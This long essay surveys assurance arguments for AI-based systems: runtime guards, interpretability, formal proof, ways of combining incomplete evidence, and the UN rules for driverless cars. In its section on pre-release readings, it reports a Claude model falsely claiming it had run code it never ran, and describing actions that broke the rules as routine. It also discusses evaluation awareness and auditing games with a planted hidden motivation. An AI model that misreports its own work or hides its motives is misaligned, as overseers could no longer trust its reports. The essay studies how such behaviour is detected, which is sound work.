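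Another approach checks whether the perception system is working normally, not whether it is right. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an "environmental guard", which detects unfamiliar conditions, and a "health guard", which makes small changes to the input and looks for unstable outputs. A few lines of conventional code could have counted how often Uber's system relabelled the same object, and slowed the car down. That would catch a system that keeps changing its output, but not one that is consistently wrong. Recognising unfamiliar inputs may also require another learned component, like SMIRK's anomaly detector, which rejected far too many images of a construction worker.

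### Partial answers for cars

The guard can use a simpler model of the road than the AI system does. Automatic emergency braking, for example, can work with a radar and conventional software. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers strong assurance of such a system feasible for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

Forward collisions are only one kind of crash, though. One American study sorted accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and self-driving cars may have accidents that people don't. In tests by the American Automobile Association, emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the possible reply that the exact circumstances hardly matter at the last second, because the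 car can only brake or swerve. Having only two options makes it easier to choose a response, but the guard still has to detect the danger.

Engineers can also give the guard its own sensors and a separately trained network. This network can have an easier task than the main one because it can draw a generous box around every object and keep the car out of the boxes, without telling a cyclist from a pedestrian or working out where either is looking. Bloomfield and Rushby say that it is hard to provide credible assurance that a simpler network is more reliable, although intuitively it should be.

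One proposal is to use the learned guard as a middle layer, like the limitation system in a nuclear plant, which intervenes before conditions become dangerous so that the assured shutdown system rarely has to act. In a car, the main network might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The emergency brake, which only detects an obstruction, would then stop the car violently. A middle layer could change lanes earlier as a precaution. If the middle layer fails, the emergency brake still stops the car, though harshly, so modest evidence of the middle layer's reliability is enough.

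This is a sensible way to make emergency braking tolerable, but the safety claim still depends on the emergency brake. For hazards the brake can't detect, the middle layer is the only protection left, and the modest evidence for it is no longer enough.

The most convincing answer is to narrow the operating domain until a simple guard covers it. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several emergency guards, each for its own small domain, such as radar with braking for heavy traffic and cameras with speed control for open highways. A selector would detect the current domain and activate its guard. The selector might have to be learned, but telling heavy traffic from an open highway is much easier than finding every pedestrian.

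A vehicle on a separate track, or a truck in a closed mine, could satisfy ASTM's coverage rule because it could have a guard for every condition it will meet. On a city street, engineers would find many conditions without an assured guard, so the rule would keep the car out. A company that wants to drive there anyway has to combine evidence from the guards with evidence about the learned perception system.

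### What guards cost

A guard can cause harm by acting when it shouldn't. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data, because such a roll was considered physically implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a time during the recovery.

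According to Littlewood and Rushby, the monitor did what its designers had specified, but the designers had chosen a poor indicator of faulty data. Proving the code correct would not have helped.

Designers who try to avoid false alarms can end up suppressing real ones. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

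False alarms may require stronger evidence than missed dangers. A missed danger causes harm only if the main system has already failed, so Littlewood and Rushby think a one in 1,000 chance that the guard has a relevant fault can be good enough. But a faulty guard can raise a false alarm even when the main system is working. If false alarms have severe consequences, engineers may need to reduce the chance of a relevant fault to one in a million, unless they can show that a faulty guard would rarely raise a false alarm.

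A guard that controls a car's emergency brake may brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into the car. The main system therefore has to learn to avoid triggering the guard, and may reject a safe, efficient manoeuvre because the guard would react to it. This means engineers can't design the two entirely separately, even though the safety argument depends on keeping them independent.

Guards also make systems less useful. If the hypothetical drone surveys a square site one kilometre across, a margin of 220 metres on every side leaves it only 31% of the area. Better sensors, a tighter turn or a lower speed would recover some of the lost area. Improving the network would not, because the margin is calculated for the worst possible network behaviour.

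### No safe state, or no definable harm

Littlewood and Rushby say that the two-channel design is most suitable for systems with a safe state. Sizewell B has one because it can shut down, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. In an aircraft, a monitor can disconnect a faulty subsystem only if something else can take over its job. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a design in which a learning autopilot has a conventional recovery function and the human pilot backs up both. An aircraft without a pilot would need another assured way to keep flying or land.

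Stopping is not always safe for cars. A stopped car may block a fire engine even when the car itself is in little danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents reported by the City of San Francisco in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

For other tasks, nobody can specify the harm in a form that a guard can check. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a guard on behaviour infeasible where engineers can't easily define the limits of acceptable behaviour. A conventional guard could block a drug dose above a fixed maximum, but it would generally need to be good at diagnosis itself to recognise that a diagnosis is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, see the same difficulty in office work such as research and correspondence, where correctness is hard to specify or check. Engineers can limit which files and accounts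 a general-purpose AI agent can reach, but those limits won't stop it from putting bad advice in a letter it is allowed to write.

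## What partial explanations add

For diagnosis or written advice, a guard would need nearly the same ability as the component it checks, so the safety case must include evidence about the component itself. Engineers can't explain all of a large network, but they can sometimes explain why it produced one output, what some of its internal numbers represent, or why it can never break a particular rule. Lee and colleagues count formal proofs and findings about a model's mechanisms among seven families of evidence for AI safety cases. Each supports a different claim, and some of those claims are much weaker than they look.

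### Explaining an output after the fact

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case for a network that uses 25 features from intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression, a standard readable model.

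The team used three explanation tools, and attached each one to a specific claim:

- **The training data were suitable.** The team was unsure whether to train on patients whose tube had to go back in within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. A tool then estimated how much each training example had helped or harmed that prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were failed removals, so the team left such patients out.
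- **The predictions rest on sensible medical factors.** Another tool ranked the features by their influence on the output. Sedation level, oxygen supply and ventilator mode came top, while age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. This matched what clinicians expected.
- **The predictions do not hang on a single measurement.** For a 78-year-old woman whom the network would have kept on the ventilator, the tool had to change at least five features to reverse the prediction.

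The first and third claims each rest on evidence from one patient. Jia and colleagues say they would need many more patients to show robustness, and that the explanations do not justify using the network in a hospital. Clinical trials would often still be necessary.

A more basic criticism is that the explanation may not match what the network computes. Cynthia Rudin argues that a simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it. If a simple rule agrees with the network on 90% of patients, it misdescribes the network on the other 10%, and those may be the unusual patients a safety case most needs to cover. In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues raised a similar objection to heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. If a map highlights one area of a chest X-ray,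 a doctor can't tell from it whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant in the same place. They recommended thorough validation instead.

The ventilator ranking has a related weakness. It averages over the whole dataset, so a dangerous rule that affects a small group of patients, as the asthma rule did in the pneumonia model, might hardly show up. The scores also depend on which reference patient the researchers choose. They used one with the lowest recorded value of every feature, who is unlikely to resemble anybody in the hospital.

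Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start, and Jia and colleagues agree that this is better when the readable model performs about as well as an unreadable one. No readable model did in their comparison, but they tested only basic ones, not the newer kind that Caruana's team developed.

After-the-fact explanations seem more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the tool had ranked ethnicity first, the team would have had good reason to stop and investigate, even if the tool was only roughly accurate. A ranking that looks sensible supports only the claim that nothing obviously wrong appeared in the patients and averages the team examined.

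### Reading a network's internal numbers

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside the network itself. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns these numbers into English. Anthropic develops the Claude language models, and the tool uses two modified copies of the model under study:

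1. One copy receives an activation and writes a short text about it.
2. The other copy receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that the text must then contain much of the information in the activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure accuracy as

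1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The researchers' tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. These scores are for a single layer, somewhere past the middle of the network, so they don't mean that the tools cover 60 to 80% of the model. They also don't mean that 60 to 80% of the statements are true, because nothing in the training directly rewards truth. One text about a rhyme involving a rabbit mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the rhyme. The researchers found that the texts are usually right about themes but less reliable on details, and they put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring words.

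The most convincing result is a bug the researchers traced. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the tool's texts repeatedly described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, well before the model produced any Russian. The user's message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They then searched the training data and found the likely cause, a set of examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Anyone with access to the data can confirm that those examples exist, even if they don't trust the tool.

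They also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the output. When the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the text to be about a mouse, converted the edited text back into numbers, and used the difference to alter the model's activation. The ending changed as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation was related to the planned rhyme, but a 50% success rate gives far less control than an engineer has over the terms in a braking formula.

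### Internal readings before release

Anthropic already uses these readings when deciding whether a model is fit to release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes the procedure. Monitoring software first flagged worrying transcripts. An AI investigator based on Claude then looked for places where the internal readings differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

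In one transcript, the model wrote computer opponents for a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no means of running code. The readings at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In other cases, the model described actions to the user as routine while the readings labelled them as against the rules. Anthropic concluded that the findings resembled those for earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

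The browser game finding is useful because a reviewer can check from the transcript that no code ran, and the reading suggests that the false report was more than a mix-up. But the exercise has large gaps as evidence for a safety claim about the whole model. The investigator looked at transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so it was not searching for problems that left no trace in behaviour. All the readings came from an early snapshot of the model, and further training could have changed what they would show. Anthropic also says the tool takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript, because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation.

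Even an accurate reading of a model's state may not show how that state affects behaviour. Anthropic also looks for test awareness in the readings. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company's report on the later Mythos 5.2 barely estimates how much that awareness changes what the model does.

### If nobody finds a dangerous mechanism

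If researchers search a model for hidden motivations and find none, the developer still can't conclude that it has none. The researchers may have looked in the wrong layer, the mechanism may be spread over many layers, or the tool may be unable to represent it.

Failing to find a problem is evidence that there isn't one if the search would probably have found it. Researchers can measure how often a search succeeds by hiding something for others to find. Anthropic trained a model to have a secret motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors using the new tool identified the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that created it. With other tools, they succeeded less than 3% of the time.

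These figures show how little a clean audit would currently add. Suppose a safety team believes that there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden motivation, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit detects a real one 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the remaining probability is

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9)

or 8.6%. With a tool that detected 95% of hidden motivations, the same clean result would reduce the probability to about 0.6%.

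The 15% figure is probably too pessimistic in one respect. An auditor failed unless it identified the exact motivation, but a real safety team would investigate as soon as it noticed the chocolate. But the planted motivation gave auditors dozens of clues, and a real one might give them hardly any. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model and interprets the results cautiously. So the reply is right in principle, and developers should keep publishing detection rates, but we can't infer from rates on planted motivations how well the tool would find a kind that nobody has thought to plant.

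### Proving that a network has a property

Mathematical proof avoids this problem because it covers every case that meets the stated conditions. The standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had a table of advice too large for the drone's computer, so they trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 internal units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn.

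In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published a program that can prove properties of these networks. One such property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying fast towards the drone. The proof works roughly like this:

1. Each internal unit passes on its input if the input is positive, and otherwise outputs zero.
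2. If we fix which units are "on", the whole network becomes a linear formula, which standard methods can check.
3. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰, so no computer can check them one by one.
4. The program therefore searches for an input that would break the property, and fixes a unit as on or off only when it can't make progress otherwise. Many units can't change state within the given range of distances and angles, which rules out most combinations.
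5. If the program finishes, it has either found an input that breaks the property or proved that none exists.

Katz and colleagues proved this property for most of the networks, and found inputs that broke some other properties. Testing could never prove this, because the range contains infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed. The proof still assumes that the sensors report the right distance and that rounding in the drone's computer doesn't matter. It also covers only the advice, and whether the drone then avoids a collision depends on how quickly it turns and what the other aircraft does.

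The pedestrian detector is a much worse candidate, partly because of its size. Engineers also can't specify what counts as a person in an image the way they can write down "almost straight ahead" as a range of angles. They can state a narrower property, for example that the detector still finds a particular pedestrian when any of the image's pixels change by up to 1%. This would rule out some malicious alterations to that image, but it wouldn't help with a photograph of a different pedestrian who uses a wheelchair, which differs from the first by far more than 1%.

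### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed using proof much more widely. Their "Guaranteed Safe AI" approach would require a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states the outcomes to avoid. A verifier would then prove that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or that the chance of violating it is below some limit.

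The main objection is that producing the proof is easier than showing that the world model is accurate. The proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate, which people have to establish by observation and judgement. This looks feasible for the geofenced drone, since its world model needs little more than position, speed, wind and the radius of a turn. For a car that relies on cameras, the model would have to describe how people look in every kind of light and clothing, which is the specification the engineers lacked from the start.

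Supporters can reply that the world model only has to be cautious. It might allow for pedestrians stepping in any direction at any moment, without predicting which ones will. But a car that cautious would brake very often on a busy street, and it would still have to detect the pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative. That seems fair for general-purpose AI in open surroundings, but it is too harsh for narrow systems with a few measurable inputs.

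### Cheaper proofs

Proof used to take so much work that engineers reserved it for small pieces of critical software, but this is changing quickly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means they rewrote it so that a computer can check every step. The original proof is more than a hundred pages of advanced mathematics.

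If AI can do that, it can probably also prove things about ordinary safety software at a price many more companies could afford. Guards may therefore benefit most. A company could prove that a fairly complicated geofence or braking monitor meets its specification, where previously it would have kept the guard very simple or relied on reviewers.

Better provers help less with the networks themselves. "Detects pedestrians" has no short, agreed definition to prove, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant for centuries before anyone proved it. Provers also can't prove that a network follows a rule it sometimes breaks, and large trained networks may well break most strict rules for at least a few inputs.

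Proofs and documents that are easy to produce also create a new risk. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a coherent safety case once showed that its writers understood the system, but no longer does when AI can generate one. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but a person still has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the one that matters.

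### A test for partial explanations

The value of each of these explanations depends on whether it justifies a conclusion about situations nobody has tested. The explanation of the laser system justifies one, because the system's output depends only on an object's size and position.

Knowing that a system relies on a cue is much more useful for predicting its failures if that cue is the only one it uses. Suppose researchers discover that the pedestrian detector responds to moving legs. If it responds to nothing else, engineers can predict that it will miss people in wheelchairs. They can predict very little about wheelchairs if legs are one cue among hundreds, because the other cues might make up for the missing one. Interpretability research usually shows that a system uses a cue, without showing that it uses no others. The ACAS Xu proof supports predictions within its stated range of distances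 and angles because it accounts for everything the network could do there.

The engineers can still use the weaker finding to decide what to test next. They could photograph people in wheelchairs and see whether the detector misses them. If it does, they have found a fault that the original test didn't reveal. If it doesn't, they have learned that legs are not essential, but they still don't know what the detector uses instead.

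Barrett and colleagues would require the person who approves a system to show this kind of understanding. For instance, that person would have to predict how the system will behave. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The explanation itself may be a simplification, as long as it is "true enough" for the decision. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots, and devised suitable tests of understanding, though nobody has taken them yet.

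## Combining several incomplete arguments

Whoever approves the car with the pedestrian detector will probably have to work with several incomplete arguments. The test record covers too few miles, the process evidence doesn't support a particular failure rate, the guard can't find pedestrians without another learned component, and the explanations account for only part of what the network does. Engineers often put more than one argument into a safety case, so that the claim can still hold if one of them turns out to be wrong.

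*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) compares combining arguments to having somebody else check your arithmetic. For the main protection software at the Sizewell B reactor, engineers argued both from the quality of the design process and from direct examination of the finished software. A British defence standard suggested combining a mathematical proof with statistical testing. Sometimes the arguments differ only in that two teams examine the same evidence without talking to each other.

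Independent checking has limits, even when the checkers are very good. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists who measured constants such as the speed of light and reviewed one another's work for over a century. The physicists were still overconfident about the accuracy of their results.

### Supporting the whole claim or part of it

Two arguments can each support a whole claim, or each can cover a different part of it. A safety case diagram shows both arrangements as two branches under one claim, but they affect the remaining doubt very differently.

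*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example of two arguments for the same claim, that a program contains no unreachable code. Engineers are 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. If the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% are independent, the combined doubt is their product, 0.5%.

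In their other example, engineers divide the risk into parts. Hazard A alone accounts for 60% of it, hazard B alone for 30%, and everything else for 10%. The engineers are 90%, 95% and 80% confident about these parts. Bloomfield and Rushby take the weighted average, which is 90.5%.

This average overstates confidence in the system if the system is acceptable only when the engineers are right about all three parts. In that case, confidence can't exceed 80% and could be as low as 65%, which is 100% minus the sum of the three doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby used to add up doubts this way, but stopped recommending it for general use because it gives very low figures for large arguments. The 65% figure still seems more relevant than the average for a regulator who needs every part to be safe.

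The car's radar guard against forward collisions on motorways and its test record with pedestrians in town cover different parts of the claim, so even a very good guard does not reduce the doubt about pedestrians.

### What a shared assumption does to the doubt

Suppose two arguments support the same claim about the car, and each leaves 10% doubt. If either argument is sound, the claim is true. To be cautious, we can assume that the claim is false if both are unsound. If the doubts are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

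Now suppose that both arguments depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong. This accounts for 5 points of each argument's doubt. The rest comes from a separate weakness in each argument, with probability d, where

0.05 + 0.95 × d = 0.10

so d is about 5.3%. The chance that both arguments are unsound is then

0.05 + 0.95 × d²

which also comes to about 5.3%. (The two figures match only because the shared doubt is half of the total.) The second argument has cut the doubt roughly in half, not to a tenth. A third argument with the same shared assumption would reduce it only to 5.01%. If the engineers instead investigated the assumption and halved the chance that it was wrong, two arguments would leave 2.8%.

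When a system is opaque, the arguments for its safety can easily share an assumption without anyone noticing. A team might have written the operational profile for its car before electric scooters became common. The training images and the tests would then include hardly any scooter riders, because the team chose both from that profile. The guard may also fail to allow for scooters. If it brakes only for people within two metres of the car's path, it allows for walking pace, but a scooter rider at 5 metres per second covers seven metres in the last 1.4 seconds before a collision. The process evidence, the test record and the guard would all seem to support the claim, even though none of them adequately accounts for scooters.

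The rules for labelling images can cause the same trouble. If the labellers don't mark people who are sitting on the ground, the network learns to ignore them, and the test counts ignoring them as correct.

### How much a second line helps

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate how doubt about a test's assumptions affects confidence in its result. If a system handles 4,603 demands without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the test was realistic. If there is a 1% chance that it wasn't, their total doubt roughly doubles, to 2%. More testing reduces only the half that comes from the limited number of demands tested.

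They then consider two testing arguments. Each leaves 10% doubt even if its assumptions are right, and has a 10% chance that they are wrong. Either argument alone supports 81% confidence. With both, the result depends on how likely the two sets of assumptions are to be wrong together:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are wrong | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
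| 1% | 89.1% |

With two tests, confidence can't exceed 90%, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound tests are no better than one. Different kinds of evidence can raise it further. Combining a test with a proof that the software has no faults gives 98.1% confidence, against 81% from the test alone and 90% from the proof alone. This figure holds only if the assumptions behind the test and the proof are independent, which Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt. Engineers who were wrong about the system's operating conditions may well have misunderstood its requirements too.

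*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a fuller model of testing combined with verification, a check that the software matches its specification. The claim is again that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The specification may be wrong, and so may the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each test succeeded. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a system always passes verification against a wrong specification, and always passes tests scored by a faulty oracle.

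In one example, testing or verification alone left 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. In another, the expert thought the oracle was more likely to be wrong if the specification was wrong (50%) than if it was right (12.5%). Testing alone then left 7.4% doubt, and adding verification only reduced this to 6.2%.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases where favourable evidence made the expert less confident. In one, the expert's confidence in the claim fell from 99.6% to 67% after 17,921 tests without a failure.

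This strange result has a sensible explanation. The expert's initial beliefs implied that a properly specified system would probably fail about once in 2,500 demands, so the expert expected about seven failures. When there were none, the expert began to suspect that the oracle was missing failures. In this example, a faulty oracle usually occurs with a wrong specification, and a system built to a wrong specification is probably unreliable.

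Adding a second line of argument can also lower confidence. In another example, 10,006 clean tests raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but confidence fell to 96.7% when the system then passed verification. The expert had thought that only about 1% of such systems were free of faults, so a pass was surprising, and roughly a hundred times more likely if the specification was wrong than if it was right. The expert's doubt about the specification therefore rose from 0.04% to 3.7%.

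Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs in these examples seem unrealistic, and they don't know how often the problem would arise with real experts. Their cautious assumptions may also exaggerate it. Engineers should still take the general point seriously. If a test program reports that the pedestrian detector missed nobody in a million images, they should probably check the test program before trusting the result, for example by giving it some deliberately wrong outputs to see whether it marks them as errors.

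### Looking for reasons the argument could fail

None of these calculations can reveal a shared assumption that nobody has noticed. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and reviewing safety cases, includes a deliberate search for such problems. In this method, a "defeater" is a reason that an argument could fail. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) worry that people who review only positive arguments are prone to confirmation bias.

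For the car, one defeater might be "the operational profile leaves out scooters". The team could defeat it with traffic surveys showing no scooters where the car will drive. If the surveys show plenty of scooters, the team has to change the car, its operating domain or the argument. The team can accept a defeater as a remaining doubt only if it poses a negligible risk. Small doubts can add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved minor warnings from an analysis tool might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

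The search is supposed to continue until no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is demanding for a brake controller, and I doubt anyone could meet it for a pedestrian detector on city streets.

A self-driving car's engineers can list scooters and wheelchairs as possible problems, but hardly anybody would have listed small stickers on traffic signs before researchers tried them. Looking for shared assumptions is still worthwhile, because a team that does so will find more of them than a team that only collects supporting evidence.

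### Connecting the detector to the whole car

A safety case can also fail because nobody has connected its parts. The SMIRK team required its network to identify 93% of pedestrians, but no calculation linked that figure to an acceptable risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that makes such links explicit. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The case should weigh safety against other values such as fairness, connect technical claims with social and ethical ones, and follow established safety practice.

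The structure has separate arguments about ethics, the safety of the whole system, and the AI model. For a model trained for one purpose, the argument about the model follows AMLAS, while for a general-purpose model it covers dangerous abilities and safeguards. In an example from intensive care, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis. One hazard is that it could recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers penalise such recommendations during training, and the safety case has to connect the clinical hazard to that technical decision.

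This would have forced the SMIRK team to say why 93% was enough. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and a well-connected case can still depend on one wrong operational profile.

### Should anyone put a number on confidence?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve ways of calculating confidence in a safety case and gives examples where nine produce implausible results. With one technique, a case covering 21 hazards scored 0.80 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence about one hazard from good to very bad, the score fell only to 0.77. When they then listed 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

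Another technique relied on a questionnaire about whether there was information on the staff's competence. A yes counted in their favour, even if the information showed a long history of incompetence.

Graydon and Holloway also point out that nobody has a trustworthy source for the numbers used in these calculations. People may trust a precise-looking result more than they would trust a reviewer's opinion. They conclude that there is no plausible justification for relying on these techniques to decide which critical systems to use.

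Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that people can't assess risk properly without putting a number on their confidence in a safety claim, because most of the expected failures can come from the small chance that the claim is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini add that opponents of such numbers still recommend some engineering practices over others. To defend that preference, these opponents have to argue that systems built with those practices will have fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability.

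Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the counterexamples. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers calculate confidence only after deciding that the argument is logically sound, so they would reject a case with very bad evidence about one hazard before doing any arithmetic. This deals well with that example, but not with the lack of trustworthy inputs, since Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their figures are subjective judgements.

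The figures seem most useful for comparing options. In the earlier example, investigating a shared assumption can help far more than adding a third argument, even if the 5% is really 3% or 8%. Using a figure such as 95% as a pass mark needs much stronger support. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different analysts produce similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents.

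### What each line can do for the others

Testing and process evidence answer different questions, according to Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*. Testing supports a claim about how often a system fails. Careful development and checking support a claim that it has no dangerous faults at all. The difference matters most for systems that people use very often. With their figures for three kinds of equipment, we can calculate the failure rate that would give a 90% chance of no failure over its whole life:

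| Equipment | Uses over its life | Failure rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection system | 60 | 1 in 570 |
| Critical system on one type of airliner | 3.6 million | 1 in 34 million |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | 1 in 28 billion |

Testing could establish the first of these rates but not the last. However, if engineers are 90% confident that the equipment has no dangerous faults, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, no matter how often people use it. The engineers would still not know how bad a faulty version would be, but realistic tests can at least rule out a terrible one.

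Process evidence can therefore supply the prior confidence for conservative Bayesian inference about a simple guard, but for the pedestrian detector it mainly gives reasons to trust the test results and perhaps to expect a low failure rate.

A guard with at most a 1 in 100 chance of containing a relevant fault can cut the number of clean trials needed in testing by a factor of 50, even after allowing for causes that could defeat both the guard and the main system. This applies only to hazards that the guard can detect independently of the main system.

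Engineers can use experience in service to check both the tests and the guard. Suppose the tests led them to expect the guard to intervene once in 1,000 hours, but on real roads it intervenes once in 50. Then the operational profile was probably wrong, or the main system is worse than they thought. A crash in which the guard did nothing would show that its limits were wrong or that it failed to detect the danger.

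Service records can also fail to reveal a blind spot that the detector and the guard share. If both miss a scooter rider who swerves away in time, the log shows an uneventful drive. To find such cases, the company could have people review a random sample of the camera recordings, including many hours in which nothing seemed to happen.

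## How self-driving cars are approved

Regulators increasingly want manufacturers of self-driving cars to combine test results, process evidence and safeguards in one safety case. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide requirements for these cars, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 suits places such as Japan and the EU, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same technical content, but it is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to write into their own laws.

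Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which was too optimistic for No. 185.

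### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules cover any system that does all of the driving within its operating domain, even if it sometimes hands control back to a person. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. These are the main things it has to provide, sorted by the kind of argument they support:

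| Requirement | Kind of argument |
|---|---|
| A safety management system for the car's whole life, with regular audits | Process |
| Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads | Behavioural |
| Evidence that the simulators are credible | Process and behavioural |
| A fallback that reduces the risk when something fails | Containment, if the fallback works without the part that failed |
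| Monitoring in service, incident reports and a data recorder | Behavioural |

The safety case has to connect all of this to the claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the draft rules require that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no quantitative performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that catalogues UN vehicle documents, reports that a co-chair of the group that wrote the rules confirmed this was deliberate. He explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

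The required level of safety therefore depends heavily on what "competent and careful" means. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers compare the car with a model of a good driver, define good driving behaviour directly, or combine the two. It ranks none of these approaches above the others. This flexibility is sensible for rules that have to cover both motorway systems and city taxis, but two companies could meet the same requirement with quite different levels of safety.

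Manufacturers also have to justify their choice of tests. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the vehicle-testing company Foretellix, quotes a requirement that the selected scenarios give "reasonable coverage" of the operating domain and its boundaries. According to the draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, coverage could be measured by the surroundings, the skills the car needs, the type of scenario and the traffic rules, though no single one of these is enough. Assessors can then run their own tests, including some outside the operating domain.

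A coverage score should catch a company that tested only the easy, typical conditions in its operating domain. It helps less with things nobody listed in the operational profile, such as electric scooters, because it can count only the listed categories. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that authorities keep updating and randomising the test scenarios so that manufacturers can't design a car to pass a fixed set.

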